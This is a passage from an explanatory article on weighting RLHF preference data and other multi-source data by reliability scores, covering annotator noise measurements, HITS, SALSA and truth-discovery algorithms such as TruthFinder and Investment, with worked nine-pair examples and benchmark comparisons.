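# Weighting training data and human feedback by reliability scores that sources and answers give each other

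## Why data sources are scored without known answers

Reliability scoring methods estimate how far to trust each of many data sources when nobody knows the right answers. A source is anything that supplies data, such as a website, a database, a person paid to label examples, or a language model that does the same job. The methods compare what different sources claim about the same questions and use the pattern of agreement to calculate a reliability score for each source. Computer scientists developed such methods to rank web pages, merge databases that contradict each other, and clean up crowdsourced labels. Some now apply them to the human feedback used to train language models.

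A source deserves more trust when its claims are credible, and a claim is more credible when trustworthy sources make it. Because each score depends on the other, an algorithm can start from a guess and update the two sets of scores in turn until both settle, a procedure called mutual reinforcement. Whether the result beats a simple count of votes depends on the data and how the errors are distributed.

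### How labels and preference pairs train a model

The simplest kind of training data is a label. An annotator (any source, human or model, that labels items or chooses between responses) reads a comment from a video site and marks it as hateful or harmless. The comment is an item, meaning a question with an unknown answer, and the mark is a claim, meaning one source's answer to an item. A training program then adjusts a model until the model's outputs fit the labels. The program has no access to the truth apart from those labels, so a wrong label affects the model as strongly as a right one.

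Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, such as a message from someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation. Most people can still read two replies and pick one. Their choice produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to train on such pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred response in each pair higher. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer shifts the language model towards responses that score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference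 optimization, omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

For mathematics and other tasks where a program can verify the answer, developers now train on the verified result as well as using RLHF, and this training rarely raises the question of whom to trust. They use preference data for the remaining tasks, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He also notes that this data is noisier.

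Standard training nonetheless gives every preference pair the same weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) points out that direct preference optimization typically treats a pair that split the annotators exactly like one on which they all agreed. The usual statistical model of preferences also ignores who supplied a label, because it assumes that all annotators have the same underlying preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book.

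### Why sources differ, and what checking costs

Annotators vary in expertise, attention, values and consistency, as the same review notes. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adds gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. It attributes to these the fact that reward models often put more weight on a response's length, or its agreement with the user, than on its factual accuracy. Websites also differ in reliability. One site may get a restaurant's opening hours from the owner, while the operator of another copied them three years ago and never updated the page.

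Language models that label data are also inconsistent. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three models judge the same pairs twice, swapping the order of the two responses the second time. The most consistent model changed its verdict on roughly 24% of items, and the least consistent on roughly 45%.

People could check every answer, but doing so is expensive for large datasets. Simple labels are cheap. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or about eight cents each. Preference pairs take more reading. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building a large preference dataset, reports that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes, and that fewer than twenty trained annotators needed about nine months. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate about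 $1.30 per pair, extrapolating from the crowdworker pay behind one 2022 dataset. At that price, 100,000 pairs cost $130,000, and having three more people recheck each pair costs another $390,000. Long research reports take much more reading. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree so that three or more could judge each pair of reports.

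Labelling with a language model costs far less. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a synthetic pair, with text and label both generated by models, at one to two cents. They had the labelling model vote 32 times on each pair, and on the helpfulness data about 92% of the votes fell on the winning side. That figure measures the model's consistency and, as they say, does not establish that its choices match what people prefer. A labelling model is another source of unknown quality, and cheap labels make it more urgent to work out which sources to trust.

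Even a company that could pay for the human recheck would still lack known answers for many items, because the checker's verdict on them is just another claim. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts, using a shared rubric. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect, lay between 0.087 and 0.295; researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a developer would most want known answers. A developer can mix in some items with undisputed answers, and scoring sources by their agreement is an attempt to handle the rest.

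### How unreliable the feedback is

Measured rates of bad feedback range from under 2% to nearly half, depending on the dataset and how its feedback is judged. The best-documented measurement is a few years old. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) ran eight of the highest-ranked reward models of the time on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they counted how many models gave the higher score to the one the human annotator had chosen. All eight agreed with the annotator on 37.07% of pairs, one to three agreed on 18.66%, and none agreed on 7.11%. Just under 26% of the human labels therefore had little or no support from the models. That share was 39% in the harmlessness half of the dataset and 21% in the helpfulness half.

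The reward models learned from preference data and may share its biases, so the committee's votes don't prove that a quarter of the labels are wrong. Yeh and colleagues therefore drew 40 pairs from each of four agreement levels and had three people relabel them, with explanations. These annotators could also choose "both good" or "both bad", options the original annotators had lacked. When all eight models and the new annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. In one, a user who already liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original annotator preferred the response that suggested board games again.

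By contrast, only 2% of the pairs on which the three new annotators could not agree involved a plain mistake. The rest mostly reflected differences in taste, in ideas of what makes a response helpful, and in thresholds for calling a response good enough. The 26% therefore includes both error and honest disagreement, and a reliability score that counts both as error will penalize some annotators for their opinions. The samples are small, but the contrast between the two groups is too large for sample size to explain.

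A more recent estimate for the same dataset is higher. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 38.97% of the samples in Anthropic-HH and 47.77% in SHP, a dataset derived from Reddit. In three other common datasets, it flagged 1.44%, 3.58% and 6.09%. The SHP figure is hard to take literally, because if half the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, they would be no more useful than coin flips. More likely, the software could not predict Reddit users' taste. The gap between datasets is more informative than any single figure. Banerjee and colleagues found a compatible result when they trained models on two human datasets. One dataset produced substantially worse models than the other, and the usual cleaning steps did not close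 the gap.

Other researchers compare people's judgments with each other instead of using software. Jha reanalysed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of them. If every pair has one right verdict, at least one expert was wrong in each disagreement, so the experts' average error rate is at least 25%. If some pairs have no right verdict, the figure is not an error rate. Jha also found that on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Full agreement is even rarer among five judges, occurring on about a quarter of items in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026).

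People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68.0% of comparisons, though the sample was small (75 comparisons). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar inconsistency in existing datasets. When one annotator had scored two very similar items on a 100-point scale, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in one dataset and 35.7% in another.

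For some purposes, all this averages out. Jha ranked six language models by the experts' labels and then by the crowd's, and got the same order both times. He suspects that reward model training is affected more, because it uses the labels one pair at a time, but he did not test this.

### Majority voting and the table of claims

The usual defence is majority voting, which means asking several annotators about each item and adopting the claim that most of them make. Lv and colleagues settled their report comparisons this way. Majority voting works well when annotators are about equally good and make their mistakes independently. If three such annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

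When annotators differ in accuracy, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%. Their majority is right 79% of the time, so a developer would do better to use only the first annotator's labels. The difficulty is identifying that annotator, which requires a record of who claimed what, in a table with a row for each source, a column for each item and a claim in each cell.

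Most real tables of this kind have many empty cells because each annotator sees only some of the items, and some datasets don't allow for a table at all. Jha tried four public collections of preference data and had to give up on two. In one, no two people had judged the same item. The publishers of the other had released averaged scores without any record of the annotators.

In a small example, five annotators, A to E, each judge the same nine preference pairs. In every pair, X is the truly better response and Y is the worse one, but whoever computes the scores does not know which is which.

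| Annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| B | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X |
| C | Y | Y | X | X | X | X | X | X | Y |
| D | X | X | Y | Y | X | X | X | X | Y |
| E | X | X | X | X | Y | Y | X | X | Y |
| Majority | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | X | Y |

Annotators A and B are right on all nine pairs. C, D and E are each wrong on three. On pairs 1 to 6, no two of them are wrong on the same pair, so the other four annotators outvote each mistake. On pair 9 all three are wrong, so the worse response wins by three votes to two, and that label goes into training along with the eight correct ones.

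Majority voting works down the columns, one item at a time. Reading along the rows gives some further evidence, even without an answer key. C, D and E each disagree with everyone else on two pairs, while A and B never do. This doesn't prove that A and B are right about pair 9, because the table would be identical if Y were the better response there and both had made a mistake. Even then, A and B would have the best records, with one error each against two for each of the others. A scoring method could therefore use the rows to rate A and B above C, D and E, but it remains to be seen whether the gap would be large enough for their two votes to outweigh the other three and correct pair 9.

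## Hub and authority scores

The best-known method for scoring two sets of things, each by the other's scores, comes from web search. In the 1990s, search engines mostly ranked pages by the words on them, which worked poorly for broad topics. *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (Kleinberg, 1997) gives the example of a search for "Harvard". Over a million pages contained the word, and the university's home page was not the one that used it most often or most prominently. Yahoo!, Excite and AltaVista did not use the term "search engines" on their pages.

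Kleinberg used links instead. Someone who links to a page has usually judged it worth visiting, so the link gives that page some authority. Counting the links to each page works better than matching words, but it also ranks highly pages that are popular whatever the topic. When he counted links among pages related to "java", the pages with the most links included two good sites on the programming language, along with advertisements for Caribbean vacations and the home page of Amazon Books.

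The same pages also tended to link to several of the good sites. Kleinberg called these linking pages "hubs" and the pages worth finding "authorities". A good hub links to many good authorities, and a good authority has links from many good hubs. His algorithm, now known as HITS (Hyperlink-Induced Topic Search), calculates hub and authority scores from this circular definition.

### The calculation, step by step

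HITS starts by choosing which pages to score. Kleinberg sent the query to a text search engine and kept the top 200 results. These pages rarely link to each other. For the query "java", he found only 15 links between different sites, out of 39,800 possible. He therefore added every page that the results linked to. He also added pages that linked to the results, but at most 50 per result, because some pages have hundreds of thousands of incoming links. The enlarged set usually held 1,000 to 5,000 pages. He then deleted links between pages on the same site, since most of those are for navigation.

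Every page in the set then gets an authority score, a, and a hub score, h, both starting at 1. Each round applies two rules:

- a(p) = the sum of h(q) over every page q that links to p
- h(p) = the sum of a(q) over every page q that p links to

After each round, the algorithm divides all the authority scores by one number, chosen so that their squares add up to 1, and does the same for the hub scores. This normalisation stops the scores from growing without limit and keeps the ratios between pages the same. Kleinberg found that 20 rounds were enough to settle which five to ten pages scored highest.

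For the query "search engines", HITS ranked Yahoo!, Excite, Magellan, Lycos and AltaVista as the top authorities. Kleinberg printed top results for four queries, and only one of those pages had been among the 200 text matches for its query. HITS found the others through links.

Let L be a matrix with a row and a column for every page, containing a 1 where the row's page links to the column's page and a 0 elsewhere. If a lists the authority scores and h the hub scores, the two rules become a = Lᵀh and h = La, where Lᵀ is L with its rows and columns swapped. Substituting one rule into the other shows that each full round multiplies the authority scores by LᵀL and the hub scores by LLᵀ. The entry of LᵀL for two pages is the number of pages that link to both of them, and the entry of LLᵀ is the number of pages that both of them link to.

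An eigenvector of a matrix is a set of scores that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which the scores grow or shrink is its eigenvalue. Any starting scores are a sum of eigenvectors, and each round multiplies each eigenvector in the sum by its own eigenvalue, so the one with the largest eigenvalue, called the leading eigenvector, outgrows the rest. If the second-largest eigenvalue is half the largest, then after 20 rounds the size of its eigenvector relative to the leading one has fallen to about a millionth of what it was at the start. Kleinberg proved that the authority scores converge to the leading eigenvector of LᵀL and the hub scores to the leading eigenvector of LLᵀ.

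### When the limit is unique

Kleinberg's description of the limit assumes that the largest eigenvalue is strictly larger than the next. If the two are equal, HITS still converges, but the limit depends on the starting scores (Langville and Meyer, 2005, *A Survey of Eigenvector Methods for Web Information Retrieval*).

In their example with four pages, pages 2 and 3 each link to page 1, and page 4 links to pages 2 and 3. If all four start with equal authority scores, pages 1, 2 and 3 each finish with a third of the total. If the starting scores are 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/2, page 1 finishes with half of the total and pages 2 and 3 with a quarter each. No page links both to page 1 and to either page 2 or page 3, so no score passes between page 1 and those two. Page 1's score and the combined score of pages 2 and 3 both double in every round, so the ratio between them never changes.

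If one can get from any authority to any other by repeatedly stepping back along a link to a hub and forward along another link, the leading eigenvector is unique and gives every authority a positive score. Farahat, LoFaro and colleagues (2006), in *Authority rankings from HITS, PageRank, and SALSA*, used this connectivity to characterise the networks that give non-unique or counterintuitive rankings, and proposed a modified input to HITS that restores a unique ranking for a broader class of networks.

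Disconnected groups are a problem even when their largest eigenvalues differ. Scores grow faster in the group with the larger eigenvalue, and normalisation pushes the other group's scores towards zero. The limit is then unique, but it is useless for comparing the two groups.

### PageRank and SALSA

PageRank, which Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page developed at about the same time, gives each page a single score. A page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score and few links. Langville and Meyer describe a page's score as the share of time someone would spend there if they clicked links at random forever. Brin and Page added random jumps to stop this surfer from getting trapped. In the version Google originally reported, the surfer follows a link with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to any page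 on the web. The jumps connect every page to every other, which guarantees a unique set of scores. Kleinberg pointed out that authority in this model passes directly from one authority to another, but carmakers, for example, don't link to their competitors. HITS connects them through the hubs that list them. Annotators don't vouch for each other either and are connected only by the claims they share, so HITS fits a table of claims more naturally.

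SALSA keeps the two scores but divides each page's score among its links. *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect* (Lempel and Moran, 2000) describes a walker who repeatedly follows a random link forwards from a hub to an authority, then a random link backwards to a hub. A hub with ten links passes a tenth of its score along each. Lempel and Moran proved that on a connected network where all links have equal weight, a page's authority score is proportional to the number of links it receives, and its hub score to the number it sends. Dividing the scores therefore removes the mutual reinforcement and leaves a count of links. Lempel and Moran saw this as an advantage, partly because counting takes little computation and partly because tightly linked groups of pages can dominate HITS scores more easily.

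### Annotators as hubs

HITS can be applied to a table of claims by treating each source as a hub, each claim as an authority, and each link as a source asserting a claim. For example, "X is the better response in pair 1" and "Y is the better response in pair 1" are separate authorities. A source's hub score is its reliability score. Kleinberg noticed that HITS resembled an older statistical technique that places survey respondents close to the answers they chose. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018), a review of quality control in crowdsourcing, describes a family of methods that treat workers and their answers this way. Truth-discovery researchers apply the same calculation to websites and call it Sums. *HITSnDIFFS* (Chen, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) swaps the labels, giving people authority scores and answers hub scores, but the arithmetic is the same.

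In the table of five annotators and nine preference pairs, every annotator starts with a score of 1, so each claim's first score is the number of annotators who made it. On pairs 1 to 6, X scores 4 and Y scores 1. On pairs 7 and 8, X scores 5. On pair 9, where A and B correctly chose X and the other three chose Y, X scores 2 and Y scores 3.

Each annotator's new score is the sum of the scores of their claims. A gets 4 on each of pairs 1 to 6, 5 on each of pairs 7 and 8, and 2 on pair 9, for a total of 36. B gets the same. C gets only 1 on each of pairs 1 and 2, where C alone made a mistake. With 4 on each of pairs 3 to 6, 5 on each of pairs 7 and 8, and 3 on pair 9, C's total is 31. D and E also get 31, because their mistakes follow the same pattern on different pairs.

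Repeating the calculation gives these scores, before normalisation:

| Round | A and B, each | C, D and E, each | C's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 36 | 31 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,021 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 40,086 | 33,871 | 0.845 |
| Limit | – | – | 0.845 |

We can also find the limit directly. A and B share all nine claims with each other and six with each of the others, while any two of C, D and E share five. If A and B each score a and the other three each score c, one round turns a into 18a + 18c and c into 12a + 19c. The ratio stops changing when c is about 0.845 times a, and from then on each round multiplies both scores by about 33.2.

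HITS therefore ranks the annotators correctly without an answer key, but it still gets pair 9 wrong. With A's score set to 1, the two votes for X total 2 and the three votes for Y total about 2.53. HITS would label the pair correctly only if the scores of C, D and E fell below two-thirds of A's.

They stay above that level because annotators gain points for shared answers and never lose any for disagreement. When C is the only annotator to choose Y on pair 1, C doesn't get the points that A gets there, but keeps all its other points. Pairs that everyone finds easy add the same amount to every score. With 100 more unanimous pairs in the table, the first-round scores would be 536 and 531, so A and C would be almost equal proportionally, even though those pairs contain no information about who is more reliable. Guessing would also earn a fairly high score. A sixth annotator who tossed a coin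 for each of the nine pairs would score 31.5 on average in the first round, compared with 40.5 for A and 35.5 for C.

More evidence of the same kind would not correct the result on pair 9. Suppose the table had thousands of pairs, none of them unanimous. A and B are always right, while C, D and E are each wrong on a third of the pairs, with no two wrong on the same pair except pair 9. Their scores would still be about 0.74 of A's, and three votes at 0.74 outweigh two at 1. HITS scores C, D and E lower, but the penalty is far too mild for annotators who are wrong on a third of the pairs. Scores that do subtract for disagreement, such as those from the probability models discussed later, can separate the annotators more sharply.

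SALSA does no better, because it also amounts to majority voting here. Each of the five annotators made nine claims, so SALSA gives them equal scores, and each claim's score is proportional to the number of annotators who made it.

### Endorsement and truth

The scores measure how much support a claim receives from sources whose other claims also receive support. Developers who weight training data want to know whether the claim is true, but the calculation includes no measure of truth. If Y had been the better response in all nine pairs, A and B would have been wrong every time and still have the highest scores.

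Kleinberg regarded authority as a matter of human judgment, so endorsement was close to what he wanted for web search. He reported a user study of Clever, a search system that combined HITS with an analysis of the text around links. The 37 participants rated pages on 26 topics without knowing which service had supplied them. They rated Clever's pages above Yahoo!'s hand-compiled lists on about half of the topics and below them on 19%, with no clear difference on the rest. The study supports using links to find helpful pages, but the text analysis makes it hard to tell how much HITS contributed to the result.

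On the web, the highest scores went to the most densely linked group of pages. For the query "jaguar", that group was about the Atari Jaguar games console. The football team and the car appeared only in weaker eigenvectors. A search engine can show users all three groups, but a developer who needs one label per preference pair has to choose. Dense agreement is a reason to choose a claim only if true claims attract more agreement than false ones.

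People who know the answer agree, while people who guess often give different wrong answers. Chen and colleagues rely on this to rank people by ability from their answers alone. Their calculation produces an order but can't determine which end is the top, so they compare the first and last tenth of the ranking and assume that the group whose answers vary less is more able. This assumption is sensible when a question has many possible answers, but a preference pair has only two. Everyone who gets a pair wrong gives the same answer, so their errors reinforce each other just as correct answers would, as happens with C, D and E on pair 9.

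### The advantage of making many claims

A source's score is a sum that grows with every claim, so a source can raise its score by making more claims. Langville and Meyer describe the equivalent problem for web pages, whose owners can easily raise their hub scores by adding links, which indirectly raises their authority scores too. Chen and colleagues give the example of a teacher who grades students by how many questions they answer in an online forum, and ends up rewarding those who answer many questions at random.

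The effect is large in the example. If B had judged only pairs 1, 3 and 5, and got all three right, B's first-round score would be 12, while C, D and E would have 27 each despite their three errors. At convergence, B's score would be about 0.36 of A's, and C, D and E would each have about 0.91 of A's. HITS would give a careful annotator who did a third of the work a much lower reliability score than a careless one who did all of it.

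The distortion is greatest when no two sources have judged the same item, as in one of the collections that Jha had to give up on. Each source's claims then form a separate group, and the group's scores are multiplied in every round by the number of claims in it. If one source labelled more items than any other, HITS would eventually give that source all the weight and the others none.

Dividing each source's score by its number of claims removes the advantage of making more claims. In the first round of the example with the shortened record, B would average 4 points per claim, ahead of A with 3.3 and C with 3. But averaging favors annotators who choose easy items. An annotator who judged only pair 7, on which everyone agrees, would have the highest average of all. Averaging also doesn't help with pair 9 in the original table, because all five annotators made the same number of claims there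 and the division leaves the ratios between their scores unchanged.

Averaging in both directions is worse. Chen and colleagues show that if a source's score is the average of its claims' scores, and a claim's score is the average of its sources' scores, repeated averaging makes all sources converge to the same score. They instead rank sources by the second eigenvector of this calculation, which captures the differences that take longest to disappear. They prove that this method recovers the correct order, though not which end is the top, when better sources consistently choose better answers and the data allow only one such order. In tests on synthetic data without that consistency, it also ranked sources more accurately than existing truth-discovery methods.

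The guarantee does not cover the nine-pair table. A consistent order would have to put C at one end because only C made mistakes on pairs 1 and 2. The same reasoning applies to D and E, but an order has only two ends. The second eigenvector for this table gives A and B, the two annotators who made no mistakes, a score of exactly zero. This puts them in the middle of the ranking, with C, D and E spread on both sides in an order that depends on the starting scores.

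## Scoring data sources by the claims they make

Truth discovery resolves conflicts between sources by jointly estimating which claims are true and how reliable each source is. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, give the example of a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The top results included 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. A majority vote would have picked 29,035, the most common figure, although the survey takes Wikipedia's 29,029 to be correct.

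Most truth-discovery algorithms work by mutual reinforcement and start with the same score for every source. They differ in the rules they use to update source scores and claim confidences, and each rule introduces its own bias. Below, T(s) is the reliability score of source s, C(v) is the confidence in claim v, and n(s) is the number of claims that s makes.

### Sums and Average-Log

Sums is HITS applied to claims. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, give its rules:

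- T(s) = the sum of C(v) over every claim v that s makes
- C(v) = the sum of T(s) over every source s that makes v

Sums normalises by dividing each score by the largest in its set, which leaves the same ratios as HITS, so it still gets pair 9 wrong. Like HITS, it also favours sources that cover many items, as *From Appearance to Essence* (Fang, Sheng and colleagues, 2017) points out.

Average-Log reduces that advantage. It keeps the rule for claims and changes the rule for sources:

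- T(s) = log n(s) × (the sum of C(v) over the claims that s makes) / n(s)

A source that goes from 100 claims to 200 of the same quality doubles its score under Sums but gains about 15% under Average-Log. Average-Log also stops annotators from gaming the score by judging one easy pair to get the highest average, because it multiplies the average by the logarithm of the number of claims, which is zero for a single claim.

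Sums gave B only 0.44 of C's score in the first round when B judged just pairs 1, 3 and 5, even though B got all three right and C had made three mistakes. Average-Log raises the ratio to 0.67, which is fairer but still scores B below C. In the full table, Average-Log still gets pair 9 wrong, as plain averaging did.

### Investment

Under both of these rules, a source collects the full confidence of each claim it makes, even if hundreds of other sources had already made the claim. Investment makes sources share the credit. Each source divides its score equally among its claims, like an investor splitting a fund, and takes back a share of each claim's confidence in proportion to its stake. Li and colleagues give the formulas, which amount to this:

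- stake of s on each of its claims = T(s) / n(s)
- C(v) = (the total stake on v) to the power 1.2
- new T(s) = the sum, over the claims v that s makes, of C(v) × (the stake of s on v) / (the total stake on v)

The exponent matters most. If it were 1, every source would get back exactly what it staked. With 1.2, each unit staked on a claim returns the total stake on that claim raised to the power 0.2, so well-supported claims bring a higher return. The sources that made those claims then have more to stake in the next round, and their advantage grows with each round.

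Compounding corrects pair 9 in the nine-pair table. After one round, C, D and E each have 0.95 of A's score, a milder penalty than under Sums. But the ratio falls every round and is 0.65 after eight. A and B then have more combined stake than the other three, so X wins.

However, the ratio never settles at a value above zero, so the answer depends on when the calculation stops. If C, D and E had shared seven mistakes instead of one, their scores would have grown relative to A's, and the same compounding would have strengthened the wrong answers.

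Investment also reverses the bias of Sums, favoring sources that make few claims. A source with a single claim stakes as much on it as a hundred equally trusted sources with a hundred claims each would together. When B judges only three pairs, it stakes a third of its score on each and scores about 10% higher than A after one round. This helps B, but a careless source with three claims would have just as much influence.

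### TruthFinder

TruthFinder, which dates from 2008 and is thus older than Investment, avoids both biases by treating a source's score as the probability that one of its claims is true. The score is a plain average, so neither many claims nor few give a source an advantage in themselves:

- T(s) = the average of C(v) over the claims that s makes
- support σ(v) = the sum of –ln(1 – T(s)) over the sources that make v
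- C(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(–γσ(v)))

The logarithm comes from multiplying probabilities. If two sources are each right 80% of the time and err independently, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. It also makes the gap in weight between good and mediocre sources much larger than it is under Sums. A source with a score of 0.99 adds 4.6 to a claim's support, and a source with a score of 0.8 adds 1.6. The better source therefore counts nearly three times as much, compared with about 1.24 times as much under Sums.

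When values can partly agree, such as two overlapping lists of a book's authors, TruthFinder adds some of each claim's support to similar claims. The factor γ reduces the support to account for sources that are not independent.

The winner of pair 9 depends on γ. With all scores starting at 0.8 and γ = 1, A reaches 0.995 after one round and C reaches 0.961. The two votes for X then have a total support of 10.4, against 9.8 for the three votes for Y, so TruthFinder chooses X. With γ = 0.1, the scores are 0.655 and 0.634, and Y wins by 3.0 to 2.1. Waguih and Berti-Équille (2014), in *Truth Discovery Algorithms*, used 0.1 in their tests. On their book data, values from 0.2 to 0.8 made no significant difference to precision, so the setting matters mainly for close calls, which are also where a developer most wants help.

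TruthFinder can fail even on simple cases. Waguih and Berti-Équille describe an example in which four sources name the employers of four database researchers. One source is right about all four, but TruthFinder gave every source the same score and found the right employer for only one researcher.

### Rival claims and difficult items

With γ = 1, TruthFinder's second round gives both X and Y on pair 9 a confidence above 0.9999, even though one of them must be wrong. The formula computes a claim's confidence only from the sources that make it, so the conflict between X and Y doesn't lower either score.

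2-Estimates treats a source's claim about an item as a vote against every rival claim. The confidence in a claim is an average over all sources that answered the item, where each source contributes T(s) if it made the claim and 1 – T(s) if it made another. On pair 9, where two annotators chose X and three chose Y, X gets 0.44 and Y gets 0.56 if all five have a score of 0.8, and the two values add up to 1.

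3-Estimates adds a third set of scores, for how hard each claim is to get right, so an error on a hard claim lowers a source's score less than an error on an easy one. Both algorithms rescale their scores after every round. Waguih and Berti-Équille found that the precision of 3-Estimates on the book data varied between 0.66 and 0.99 depending on one rescaling parameter. At some settings, the program gave different results each time they ran it.

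### Twelve algorithms against known answers

Waguih and Berti-Équille reimplemented twelve algorithms, including TruthFinder, 2-Estimates and 3-Estimates, and compared them with majority voting. They left out Sums, Average-Log and Investment. Most of their tests used synthetic data, for which they knew every correct answer. They generated 9,120 data sets, each with 50 sources and 1,000 items, and varied how many items each source covered, how many different answers each item attracted (from 2 to 20), and how often the sources were right. They measured precision, the share of claims marked true that are true.

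When 80% of sources always made true claims, or made them 80% of the time, precision was close to 1 for majority voting and every other method except 3-Estimates, whose precision varied between 0.9 and 1.

Results were much worse when 80% of sources were always wrong and 20% always right. With only a few possible answers per item, most methods had a precision between 0.1 and 0.4, but an algorithm called Cosine reached 0.95 in one setting with three answers per item. Cosine subtracts the trust in sources that oppose a claim from the trust in sources that support it. The other methods improved as the number of possible answers grew and the wrong sources agreed with each other less often. This improvement can't occur with two-way preference pairs, because all wrong sources must choose the same answer.

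All methods failed in a scenario that Waguih and Berti-Équille consider realistic for the web. One source was always wrong, one was always right, and the accuracy of the rest ranged from 1% to 99% along an exponential curve. Precision stayed near zero even when each source answered more items.

They also ran the algorithms on five real data sets. Accu performed best on the flight data. It estimates each source's accuracy and discounts sources that seem to copy each other. AccuNoDep is the same method without the check for copying.

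| Data set | Majority voting | TruthFinder | 3-Estimates | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of books | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.994 | 0.994 (3-Estimates) |
| Flight times and gates | 0.821 | 0.797 | 0.703 | 0.911 (Accu) |
| Weather | 0.631 | 0.644 | 0.627 | 0.644 (TruthFinder) |
| City populations | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.824 | 0.854 (AccuNoDep) |
| Biographies | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.709 (2-Estimates) |

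The table leaves out a maximum-likelihood method's perfect score of 1 on the book data, because the method was tested on a reformatted version that apparently contained no false claims to reject. Counting that result, the best method, which was different for each data set, beat majority voting by 3.2 percentage points on average.

Several of these differences are too small to mean much. The reference answers for city populations cover 301 values, so the winner's lead over majority voting amounts to about ten answers. For biographies, it is about six answers out of 2,626. The lead on the flight data is more meaningful, at about nine points on more than 16,000 values, but the winning method took roughly 120 times as long to run.

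Waguih and Berti-Équille used the known answers in the book data to tune the algorithms' parameters for the highest precision, and they attribute the strong result of 3-Estimates on that data to this tuning. They note that the best settings for books were not the best for other data. A developer without known answers could not tune the parameters this way, so they would probably get worse results on the book data.

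The reference answers can also be doubtful. For weather, the researchers used the website AccuWeather as the truth. On synthetic data, they could reproduce the low precision only by assuming that every source was right 35% of the time, so they questioned whether AccuWeather was reliable enough to use as the truth.

### Choosing a method without known answers

If no algorithm is best everywhere, someone has to choose one for each data set. Fang and colleagues first tested how many known answers are needed to make that choice. They ran twelve methods on synthetic data and ranked them on random samples of the answers. In the scenarios they plotted, the ranking was not completely right until the sample covered 60% of the items. Real data sets usually come with answers for less than 10% of their items.

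Their comparison included the three algorithms missing from the 2014 test and used the same data generator, with 50 sources, 1,000 items and 20 different answers. The SimpleLCA model in the table below treats a source's score as the probability that the source asserts the truth.

| Method | 80% of sources always right, the rest always wrong | 80% of sources right on 80% of claims, the rest on 20% | 80% of sources right on 20% of claims, the rest on 80% |
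|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.587 |
| Sums | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.639 |
| Average-Log | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Investment | 0.464 | 0.847 | 0.448 |
| TruthFinder | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.662 |
| 2-Estimates | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.638 |
| 3-Estimates | 0.184 | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| SimpleLCA | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.871 |

Investment's poor result in the first column is surprising, since counting votes gives a perfect score on the same data. The likely cause is its bias towards sources that make few claims. In these data sets a few sources covered most items and the rest covered very few, so a source that made few claims, all of them wrong, could outweigh many reliable ones. Compounding would then have reinforced that source's errors.

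The figures for 3-Estimates are odd in a different way, because two teams programmed the same published algorithm and got very different results. Waguih and Berti-Équille had measured at least 0.9 under conditions like those of the first two columns, and Fang and colleagues measured less than 0.2. The rescaling step probably behaved differently in the two programs, so I would not treat either number as evidence for or against scoring difficulty.

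Fang and colleagues then proposed a way of choosing that needs no answers. It takes each method's output as a hypothesis about the truth and asks how probable the observed claims would be if the hypothesis were correct. Under a given hypothesis, let τ(s) be the share of a source's claims that are true. When each item has one true answer, the method's score is the sum, over all claims, of

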